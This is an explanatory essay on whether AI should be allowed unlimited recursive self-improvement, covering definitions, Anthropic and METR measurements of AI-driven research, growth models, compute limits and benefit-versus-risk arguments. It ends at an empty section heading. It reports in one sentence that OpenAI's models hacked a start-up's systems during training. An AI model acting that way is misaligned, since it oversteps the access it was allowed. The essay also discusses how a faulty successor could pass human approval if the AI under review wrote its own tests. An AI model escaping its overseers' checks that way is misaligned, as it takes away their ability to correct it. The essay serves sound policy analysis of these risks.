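# Should AI be built to improve itself without limit?

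## What unlimited self-improvement means and how close AI is to it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The idea was speculation for decades, but it is now a working plan at several companies. They hand a growing share of their research to their AI systems and say that an AI able to design its own successor may be a few years away. Whether to pursue RSI with no limit set in advance is a choice, and people who argue over it often use the same words for different things. Some of their disagreement goes away once they agree on definitions.

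The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who was chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

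Given the definition, it is hard to deny that such a machine would design better machines than its makers could. But the definition does not guarantee an explosion, which also requires each gain to make the next one as easy to achieve as the last. "Explosion" now usually means a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress much faster than before, though progress may later level off. The definition also includes abilities that self-improvement does not require. An AI can speed up AI research without being good at diplomacy, so companies can discuss RSI today without claiming to have an ultraintelligent machine.

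Good's argument is about what a machine could do, but he also had a view on whether people should let it. His paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the present dispute is about that condition. The version of the passage that Gizmodo printed stops just before the quoted words, but a later book, excerpted on Bookmate, includes them.

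### Four things that go by one name

"AI is building AI" can describe something quite ordinary. For example, a researcher chooses a problem, asks a chatbot for a piece of code, reads it, fixes it, runs it and decides what to do with the result. If the code is used to train the next chatbot, this already counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the broad sense, so a listener learns very little from the term alone.

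*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "bounded self-refinement" for a narrower process, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a program that checks mathematical proofs. For example, a model drafts some code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. The process converges, and anyone can measure how well it went. Nearly all the papers in the survey study this kind of process, usually with a person who audits the outcome and decides whether to use it.

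In full RSI, AI designs, builds and tests its successors without needing people to direct the work. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement from "open-ended" RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria for judging whether it has improved. An AI could run an entire research programme on its own while still working towards a score that people had fixed beforehand, which would be full RSI but not open-ended RSI.

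The last of the four is RSI pursued without limit. "Without limit" describes what the builders have decided or left undecided, whereas assistance, refinement and full RSI are processes that people can observe happening.

### What "unlimited" means

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each AI system in a chain builds the next, and each system is called a generation. Builders pursue RSI without limit if they set no ceiling on capability, no stopping point and no requirement for human approval between generations. A ceiling is a level of capability that no generation may exceed, such as a given level of skill at breaking into computer networks. A stopping point ends the process at a set date or after a set number of generations, however capable the systems are by then. An approval requirement means that a person must approve each generation before it is built, but it doesn't determine how far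 the process goes or when it ends.

A laboratory could adopt any one of these without the others. For example, it might require approval for every generation but have no view about where to stop. Self-improvement under that policy would still be limited, but the limit would depend entirely on the approvers' decisions.

Improvement is unbounded, as distinct from unlimited, if nothing in nature, mathematics or resources would stop it. Whether it is unbounded is a contested factual question, but the answer would not settle whether to limit it. A proof that improvement could go on forever would not oblige anyone to allow it. Even if progress eventually levels off, limits may still be needed, because it may level off well past the point where people can control the result. Without limits, improvement would stop only when the supply of chips or the laws of physics stopped it.

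Some cases test these definitions. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and people only buy the chips and pay for the electricity. This is full RSI, since nobody directs the work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, describes a similar future, in which the pace of progress depends on the availability of computing power, or "compute", and the discovery of more efficient methods. People could still refuse to supply more hardware, but their ability to refuse becomes a limit only when they say in advance under what conditions they would do so.

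Requiring a person to approve each generation of an AI limits self-improvement only if that person would reject a faulty successor. An approver who can no longer follow the design may still be able to do this. Drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully knows, and their approval is meaningful because trials would have shown them if the medicine failed. But if the AI under review also designed the tests and wrote up the results, the person would probably approve a faulty successor too, and the policy would effectively allow unlimited self-improvement.

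A laboratory can also drift into full RSI without anyone proposing it. It hands AI the writing of code, later the checking of code, and later still the choice of experiments. Each step saves time and looks small. The result still counts as full RSI because the definition depends on what happens, regardless of intent. The policy is also unlimited unless someone sets a limit along the way.

Drift shows why it matters whether a person or company aims at full RSI, permits it, or fails to prevent it. They aim at it if they choose plans because they lead there, and look for another route when one fails. They permit it if they see it coming, could stop it, and let it go ahead for some other reason, such as cheaper engineering. They fail to prevent it if they had some power to stop it and didn't use it, perhaps without noticing.

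Aiming at full RSI, permitting it and failing to prevent it call for different defences. Someone who aims at it has to argue that the result is worth having, while someone who permits it can concede that the result is bad and argue that stopping it would be worse. A government that fails to prevent it may say it had no warning, but how good that excuse is depends on how hard it tried to get one. The distinction also matters for rules, because a rule against aiming at full RSI would not cover a laboratory that drifts into it.

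### How much of AI research AI now does

Anthropic has published the fullest figures. It reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that the gain in output was fourfold, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Such estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and objected to its staff survey for several reasons, including the sample size and the framing of the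 questions.

Code is the easier half. Full RSI would also require AI to decide what is worth trying, and on this the evidence in Anthropic's essay is thinner and more interesting. When someone else has fixed the goal, Claude does extremely well. Asked to make a small training program run faster, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to 4 times. (The figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, and nobody should read it as the speed-up of real training.)

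In another test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

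Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. The models' win rate rose from 51% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 64% with Mythos Preview. But these moments were chosen because the human had done poorly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

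In September, Anthropic published a broader measure of how much of its research and development (R&D) AI performs, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work involves at least collaboration between Claude and a person, and Claude does not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

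"Leads" is level 4 on a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. People therefore still oversee the work counted in the 26%.

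Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic's have a further complication, because Claude helped produce them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July, sorted them into 542 categories, had Claude study how people and AI carried out each one, and had a separate Claude assign the levels. The index also counts only work above a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement would have pushed a lot of them over it together. The rise is probably real, but its steepness may be weaker evidence of how fast Claude improved than it seems.

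None of this shows how much faster AI progress has become as a result. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* explains that if AI makes a company's research staff five times as fast, progress does not necessarily become five times as fast, because labour is only one input to research. Anthropic makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. At Anthropic, the part that has not kept up is currently the human review of code.

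On 5 November 2026, METR, an organization outside Anthropic, published the newest estimate of the overall pace of progress, based on an investigation for which Anthropic gave it access to a large amount of internal data. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports these figures and treats them as grounds for alarm. It also notes that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document released with the model) put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times, which is consistent with a doubling but does not establish one.

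The interval around the estimated doubling is wide enough to include both a fairly modest change and a dramatic one. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

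OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gone further than Anthropic in naming a goal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In a post in early September, the company reported on its effort to automate research and noted that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg. An automated researcher would come much closer to full RSI than today's assistants do, and OpenAI is plainly aiming there. Yet in December 2025 the company described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will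 fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Some newer ventures exist to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions an RSI Lab at the Japanese company Sakana AI and quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest batch of huge seed rounds went to start-ups focused on the trend. A company founded and funded to achieve RSI cannot say, as an established laboratory can, that it automates its research to get more done and that RSI happens to result.

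The same article quotes doubts from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who found some navel-gazing and some marketing in Anthropic's essay, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a more technical doubt from a researcher named Yang, who says humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang adds that the AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, so a loop left to itself might halt after one turn. Anthropic's figures give this some support. The company tested an automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents, which is impressive for a machine but leaves most of them undetected. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness across the literature: self-training works when something can check the answers and degrades otherwise.

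Part of the disagreement about how near RSI is comes from differing definitions. Axios' May report applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, and in that sense RSI has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), from August, says that the industry has yet to achieve "full" RSI, which it defines by "minimal human guidance". Ghaffary writes of "little to no help from humans". Anthropic's definition is the strictest and requires a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. A laboratory where people spend one afternoon a month choosing directions and AI does everything else would probably meet the August definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's. A company that both picks the definition and takes the measurement has considerable freedom in what it announces, which is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than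 its redactions might suggest.

### Whether, how fast, how far and who decides

By the strict definition, nobody has full RSI, and the decisions that would limit it are still open. The question "Should AI improve itself without limit?" involves several decisions, including whether to pursue full RSI at all, how fast to go, how far to go, and who should decide. Someone who thinks the benefits are enormous may still favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Speed does not settle how far to go, since a slow process with no ceiling eventually passes every point that a fast one does. Even a ceiling in the right place could be set by people who had no right to decide for everyone else.

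The answers constrain one another. If full recursive self-improvement would be unacceptable at any speed and with any ceiling, the answer to whether to build it is no. If it would be acceptable at some speeds and with some ceilings, a yes is of little use until someone specifies which. The unlimited policy is one set of answers: yes, as fast as possible, as far as possible, and decided by whoever is building the AI.

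## Whether improvement can go on without end

Even if builders set no limit on AI self-improvement, it may still reach a natural one. Whether it does, and how high that limit is, depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh these effects in a simplified case. They hold the supply of computer chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster.

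### The feedback model

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort therefore doubles whenever capability doubles, where "capability" means roughly how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of compute. The remaining unknown is r, the number of doublings of capability that each doubling of research effort yields.

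Each doubling of capability doubles the effort that goes into further improvement. If r is above 1, that doubling of effort more than doubles capability, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it less than doubles capability, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, capability keeps doubling at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth.

In the simplest version of the model, the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power r. Since effort is proportional to capability, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability and k sets the overall pace. Going from 2 to 4 is twice the gain of going from 1 to 2, but progress is 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

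At r = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. All ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take just under six years. At r = 0.7, the factor is about 1.23. The second doubling takes nearly 15 months, the tenth takes six and a half years, and the same thousandfold gain takes 30 years. Other constants change these numbers somewhat. The more general formula in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) can give factors of 0.89 and 1.35 for the same two values of r, but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

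To estimate whether r is above 1 for AI, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed for a given result fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such evidence for the compute that experiments use and for AI becoming smarter as well as more efficient. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, a range that includes both progress that soon slows down and very rapid acceleration. They give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

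### Why the model has to fail somewhere

At r = 1.2, successive doublings take 1 year, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, so the model implies infinitely many doublings, and infinite capability, within eight years. No physical process does that, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

The model can still be useful, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until the dish fills up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before then. The equation could still fit a short period in which capability rises by many factors of ten.

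Improvement also never stops at r = 0.7. Each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, but capability eventually passes any given level. In this model, r determines whether progress accelerates, but improvement is unbounded whatever r is. Anyone who believes in a ceiling has to add it as a separate assumption.

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero. They guess that the ceiling lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to do all AI research, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. About four of those orders of magnitude would make training as efficient as human learning. They admit that the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork. With the ceiling, they give about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.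 They say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

Ord's main contribution is to account for how long one turn of the loop takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. Real AI improves in steps. A developer designs, trains, tests and deploys a system, and only then can it help with its successor. Ord calls the length of one such turn the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many turns fit into any finite period. Each turn adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite over that period.

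Infinite capability would require generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without end, so capability never becomes infinite. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite. Ord illustrates the effect with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computer speeds double in two years, and the AI researchers running on the new computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. Speeds become infinite after four years. This happens only because the generation time halves each round, and a new chip factory cannot be built in a few hours.

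Ord therefore expects progress to start at the pace of human research and accelerate while AI cuts the generation time. Once that time can't be cut further, he expects steady but very fast exponential growth, which finally levels off. Growth can be faster than exponential for a while without heading towards infinity. This seems the most plausible of the available accounts, but it rests on an argument about mathematics and engineering constraints, and there is no data yet on how far generation times can fall.

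### Compute, experiments and outside signals

Some limits on self-improvement are too high to offer much reassurance. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems. Energy is also limited, because the solar system has only one star and any civilisation would reach the galaxy's 200 billion stars only slowly. Other limits are much lower. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows, and improvement could stall even earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

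Compute may be the first limit that self-improvement reaches. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could hold progress back. Many better algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a new idea might have to wait for bigger machines. Researchers also need chips for experiments, which by one estimate took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company multiplied its AI researchers without buying more chips, many of them might have to wait to run experiments. How much this would slow progress depends mainly on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that the paper cites was inconclusive. The supply of chips may also not keep growing at its recent rate, because it depends on power, capital and local consent. In the United States, local opposition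 ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Experiments also take time, and Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence cannot shorten them. Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore never be more than ten times as fast as one that does so one time in ten and otherwise guesses, however hard the problem. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even the agent that always chose best needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

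However, Luuk's cap follows from a set-up in which agents cannot invent quicker or more informative tests, but human scientists invent both. Luuk also concedes that the limit is weaker in purely digital domains, and most AI research is digital. The slow step in that research is training, which can take months for each new system. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms have shortened experiments and training runs before and could keep doing so. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove Ord's minimum, because a shorter training run still takes some time.

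Another limit is how much a system can learn from itself. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own evaluation of its work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated gains follow the same order. They cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. A study of literary translation with nine models found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved accuracy less, and it made the text more like what the revising model tended to write.

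If this pattern holds, a system that trains only on its own judgements cannot improve forever. But the pattern has only been observed in present systems and has not been proved. It also applies only when a system gets no outside feedback. A laboratory that trains a successor and times how fast it runs gets such feedback, as does an AI that submits its proofs to a checker. Deciding what is worth measuring is a harder problem, which Chen and colleagues also raise.

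### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The Davidson and Houlden estimates are for a future in which AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask whether AI's current contribution would be enough to keep progress accelerating if the supply of staff and chips stopped growing. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

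Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that tripling effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over those 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is probably still too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, because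 AI can speed up research a good deal while the acceleration still depends on more chips and more people.

The conclusion is still fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the return on each point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that return has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. Their paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, covering every stage of development, of tenfold a year. Replacing the tripling with that estimate, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean that the loop already sustains itself. But the compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding AI has grown very fast, so research effort may have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

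Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would halve, and then progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think them very likely, because AI does best where results are easy to check. For the same reason, AI might improve quickly at optimising code and proving theorems while its broader abilities improve much more slowly.

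Ord gives another reason to be cautious about any such threshold. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole process, but a measurement covers only part of it, and returns could strengthen or collapse later. Ord still counts measured returns as evidence, but also wants companies to report their generation times.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put these questions to 25 people who build AI or publish on its self-improvement. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The team found participants through published papers, conference workshops and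 personal recommendations.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 voiced technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is again the problem of the missing outside signal.

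The sharpest disagreement was between company researchers and academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. If people's views depend this much on where they work, neither group's confidence should be given much weight.

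The numbers can't represent the whole field either, because only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people worried about the subject may have been keener to discuss it. Field alone drew up the themes, and Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep such systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results they report this view from only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. The interviews are a year old and predate most of the automation figures the companies have published. They are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

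### How much of this matters for the choice

These mathematical models matter less to the decision about limits than they appear to. Davidson and Houlden roughly illustrate a gain of six orders of magnitude, the low end of their range. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. Even if improvement then stopped, people would still have to ask whether they can control the result and who should have authority over it.

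Self-improvement can also be dangerous without an explosion. Ord considers a case in which it makes progress ten times faster but doesn't otherwise change the course of that progress. Safety researchers and governments would then have a tenth of the time to respond.

If recursive self-improvement stalled near the human level, its builders would have spent a great deal of money, power and talent on a method that ordinary research might have matched, so the pursuit would be more wasteful than dangerous. Some danger would remain, because an AI can do serious harm without being superhuman, but people could have built such an AI without recursion.

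Whether to set a limit depends mainly on how far above people AI would level off, how fast it would get there, and how much warning there would be. Whether improvement is literally endless matters mainly to someone who counts on endless benefits. Builders who set no limit because they expect improvement to stall are relying on a forecast that nobody can currently make. If they set a ceiling and improvement stalls below it, they lose almost nothing. Requiring approval between generations has a larger drawback, since it takes time whether or not the process would have run away.

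## The benefits claimed, and whether they need unlimited self-improvement

The usual defence of self-improving AI is that it could end an enormous amount of suffering. Jeff Clune gives one of the fullest versions in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He is a computer scientist and a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He has lost sleep over the dangers and co-wrote a paper in *Science* that called for humanity to prioritise AI safety, but he still believes the benefits are larger. He points to parents losing children to leukaemia, people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's, and the many who lack clean water or schooling. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could let us cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to nature, and educate everyone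 almost for free.

Written out as an argument, the case needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could end a great deal of suffering.
2. Self-improvement is the fastest way to build AI that advanced.
3. Delay costs lives.
4. The expected gain is larger than the risk.

Clune argues that AI could end suffering and that this gain outweighs the risk. He assumes that self-improvement is the fastest route and that time matters. He also gives two reasons that don't depend on this argument. He thinks self-improving AI is inevitable and that it can help with safety research.

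Someone could accept all four premises and still want a ceiling, a stopping point or human approval between generations. Clune does not argue against any of these. He promises that his company will prioritise safety and scale up its efforts "as needed", which leaves the company to decide what is needed.

### Cures, and the quickest way to them

Disease is the best example for Clune's case, because leukaemia and Alzheimer's kill people whom nobody knows how to cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, also believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Dirty water is a different problem, because engineers have known how to clean water for more than a century, and people who lack clean water mostly lack money or a working government. Clune half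 concedes this when he writes that society will have to rethink completely how it allocates resources. AI could make the resources cheaper, but people would still have to decide to share them.

Even curing disease takes more than intelligence. In an essay on self-improvement quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), Anthropic concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Amodei's five to ten years could still be right, since regulators already approve drugs without decades of follow-up, but the trials they do require take time regardless of who designed the drug.

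It is less clear that self-improvement is the fastest route to such AI. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research group, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that it is neither the fastest nor the safest. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. They note that past breakthroughs in AI took human researchers much effort and many dead ends, and that people and AI are currently good at different things. A team of both should therefore find the next breakthrough sooner than an AI that is not yet ready to work alone.

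Weston and Foerster's paper is a position paper and reports no experiment comparing the two routes. Their argument also weakens as AI outpaces people in more and more respects, which they expect to happen. Once the human partner adds little, waiting for that partner slows the work, as human review of code already does at Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI might improve much faster at AI research than at other valuable work. It could then become very good at making AI without bringing a cure for Alzheimer's much closer. Clune's argument depends on gains in AI research spreading to other work, and he gives no evidence on how far they would.

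### What delay costs

How much harm a delay does depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) first counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support about ten billion people. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

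Bostrom concluded from this that anyone who counts all possible future people equally should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the argument appears to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a minute fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom estimated that removing one point of risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

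On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, and the lives that never begin are not a further loss. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) weighs these risks in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 62 million people die every year. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also at risk without it.

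### The break-even calculation

Clune gives no figures for the risk. In his closing lines he writes that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks". That claim is too weak to support his argument, because a bet that will probably win can still be a bad one if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Bostrom's paper at least compares the benefits and risks explicitly.

Let p be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, and L1 the average if it succeeds. Launching gives people L1 years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so they can expect (1 − p) × L1 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

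(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which is the same as p < 1 − L0/L1.

For L0, Bostrom takes the world's life expectancy of about 73, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40 years. For L1, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

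The figure is so high because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40. It depends little on how soon the cures arrive. If people went on dying at today's rate for 20 years after a successful launch, the figure would still be about 95%. But it depends heavily on L1. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the others apply the same formula to different people and smaller gains.

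| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 40 | 60 | 33.3% |
| 40 | 44 | 9.1% |
| 8 (someone of about 80) | 28 | 71% |
| 60 (someone of about 20) | 80 | 25% |

If superintelligence cured the main diseases but did not affect ageing, the second or third row would be more accurate. Clune's examples are diseases, but most of the 97% comes from ending ageing.

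### Waiting for a lower risk

Besides launching now or never, people could wait while safety research lowers p, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. They lose only the chance of a successful launch, so if p is 20%, the loss from a year's delay is slightly smaller, about 1.9 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research lowers p by more than that.

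If the risk p starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops by two percentage points in the first year, which is only just enough to justify a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months in this case. If the risk instead halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years.

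Even after these delays, the risk at launch can be high. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula behind the delays puts the launch at the point where p reaches about 19%, however high it was at the start. People would then be accepting almost a one-in-five chance of extinction. If the risk halves each year, the launch comes at about 3%. The risk accepted under the model therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

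Amodei thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His reason is that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what can go wrong. If he is right, even someone who cares only about people now alive should want a delay. Amodei himself concludes that companies should slow down and that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He accepts most of Clune's hopes, including their urgency, so the two differ mainly over how much a short delay would help.

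### Years that count for less

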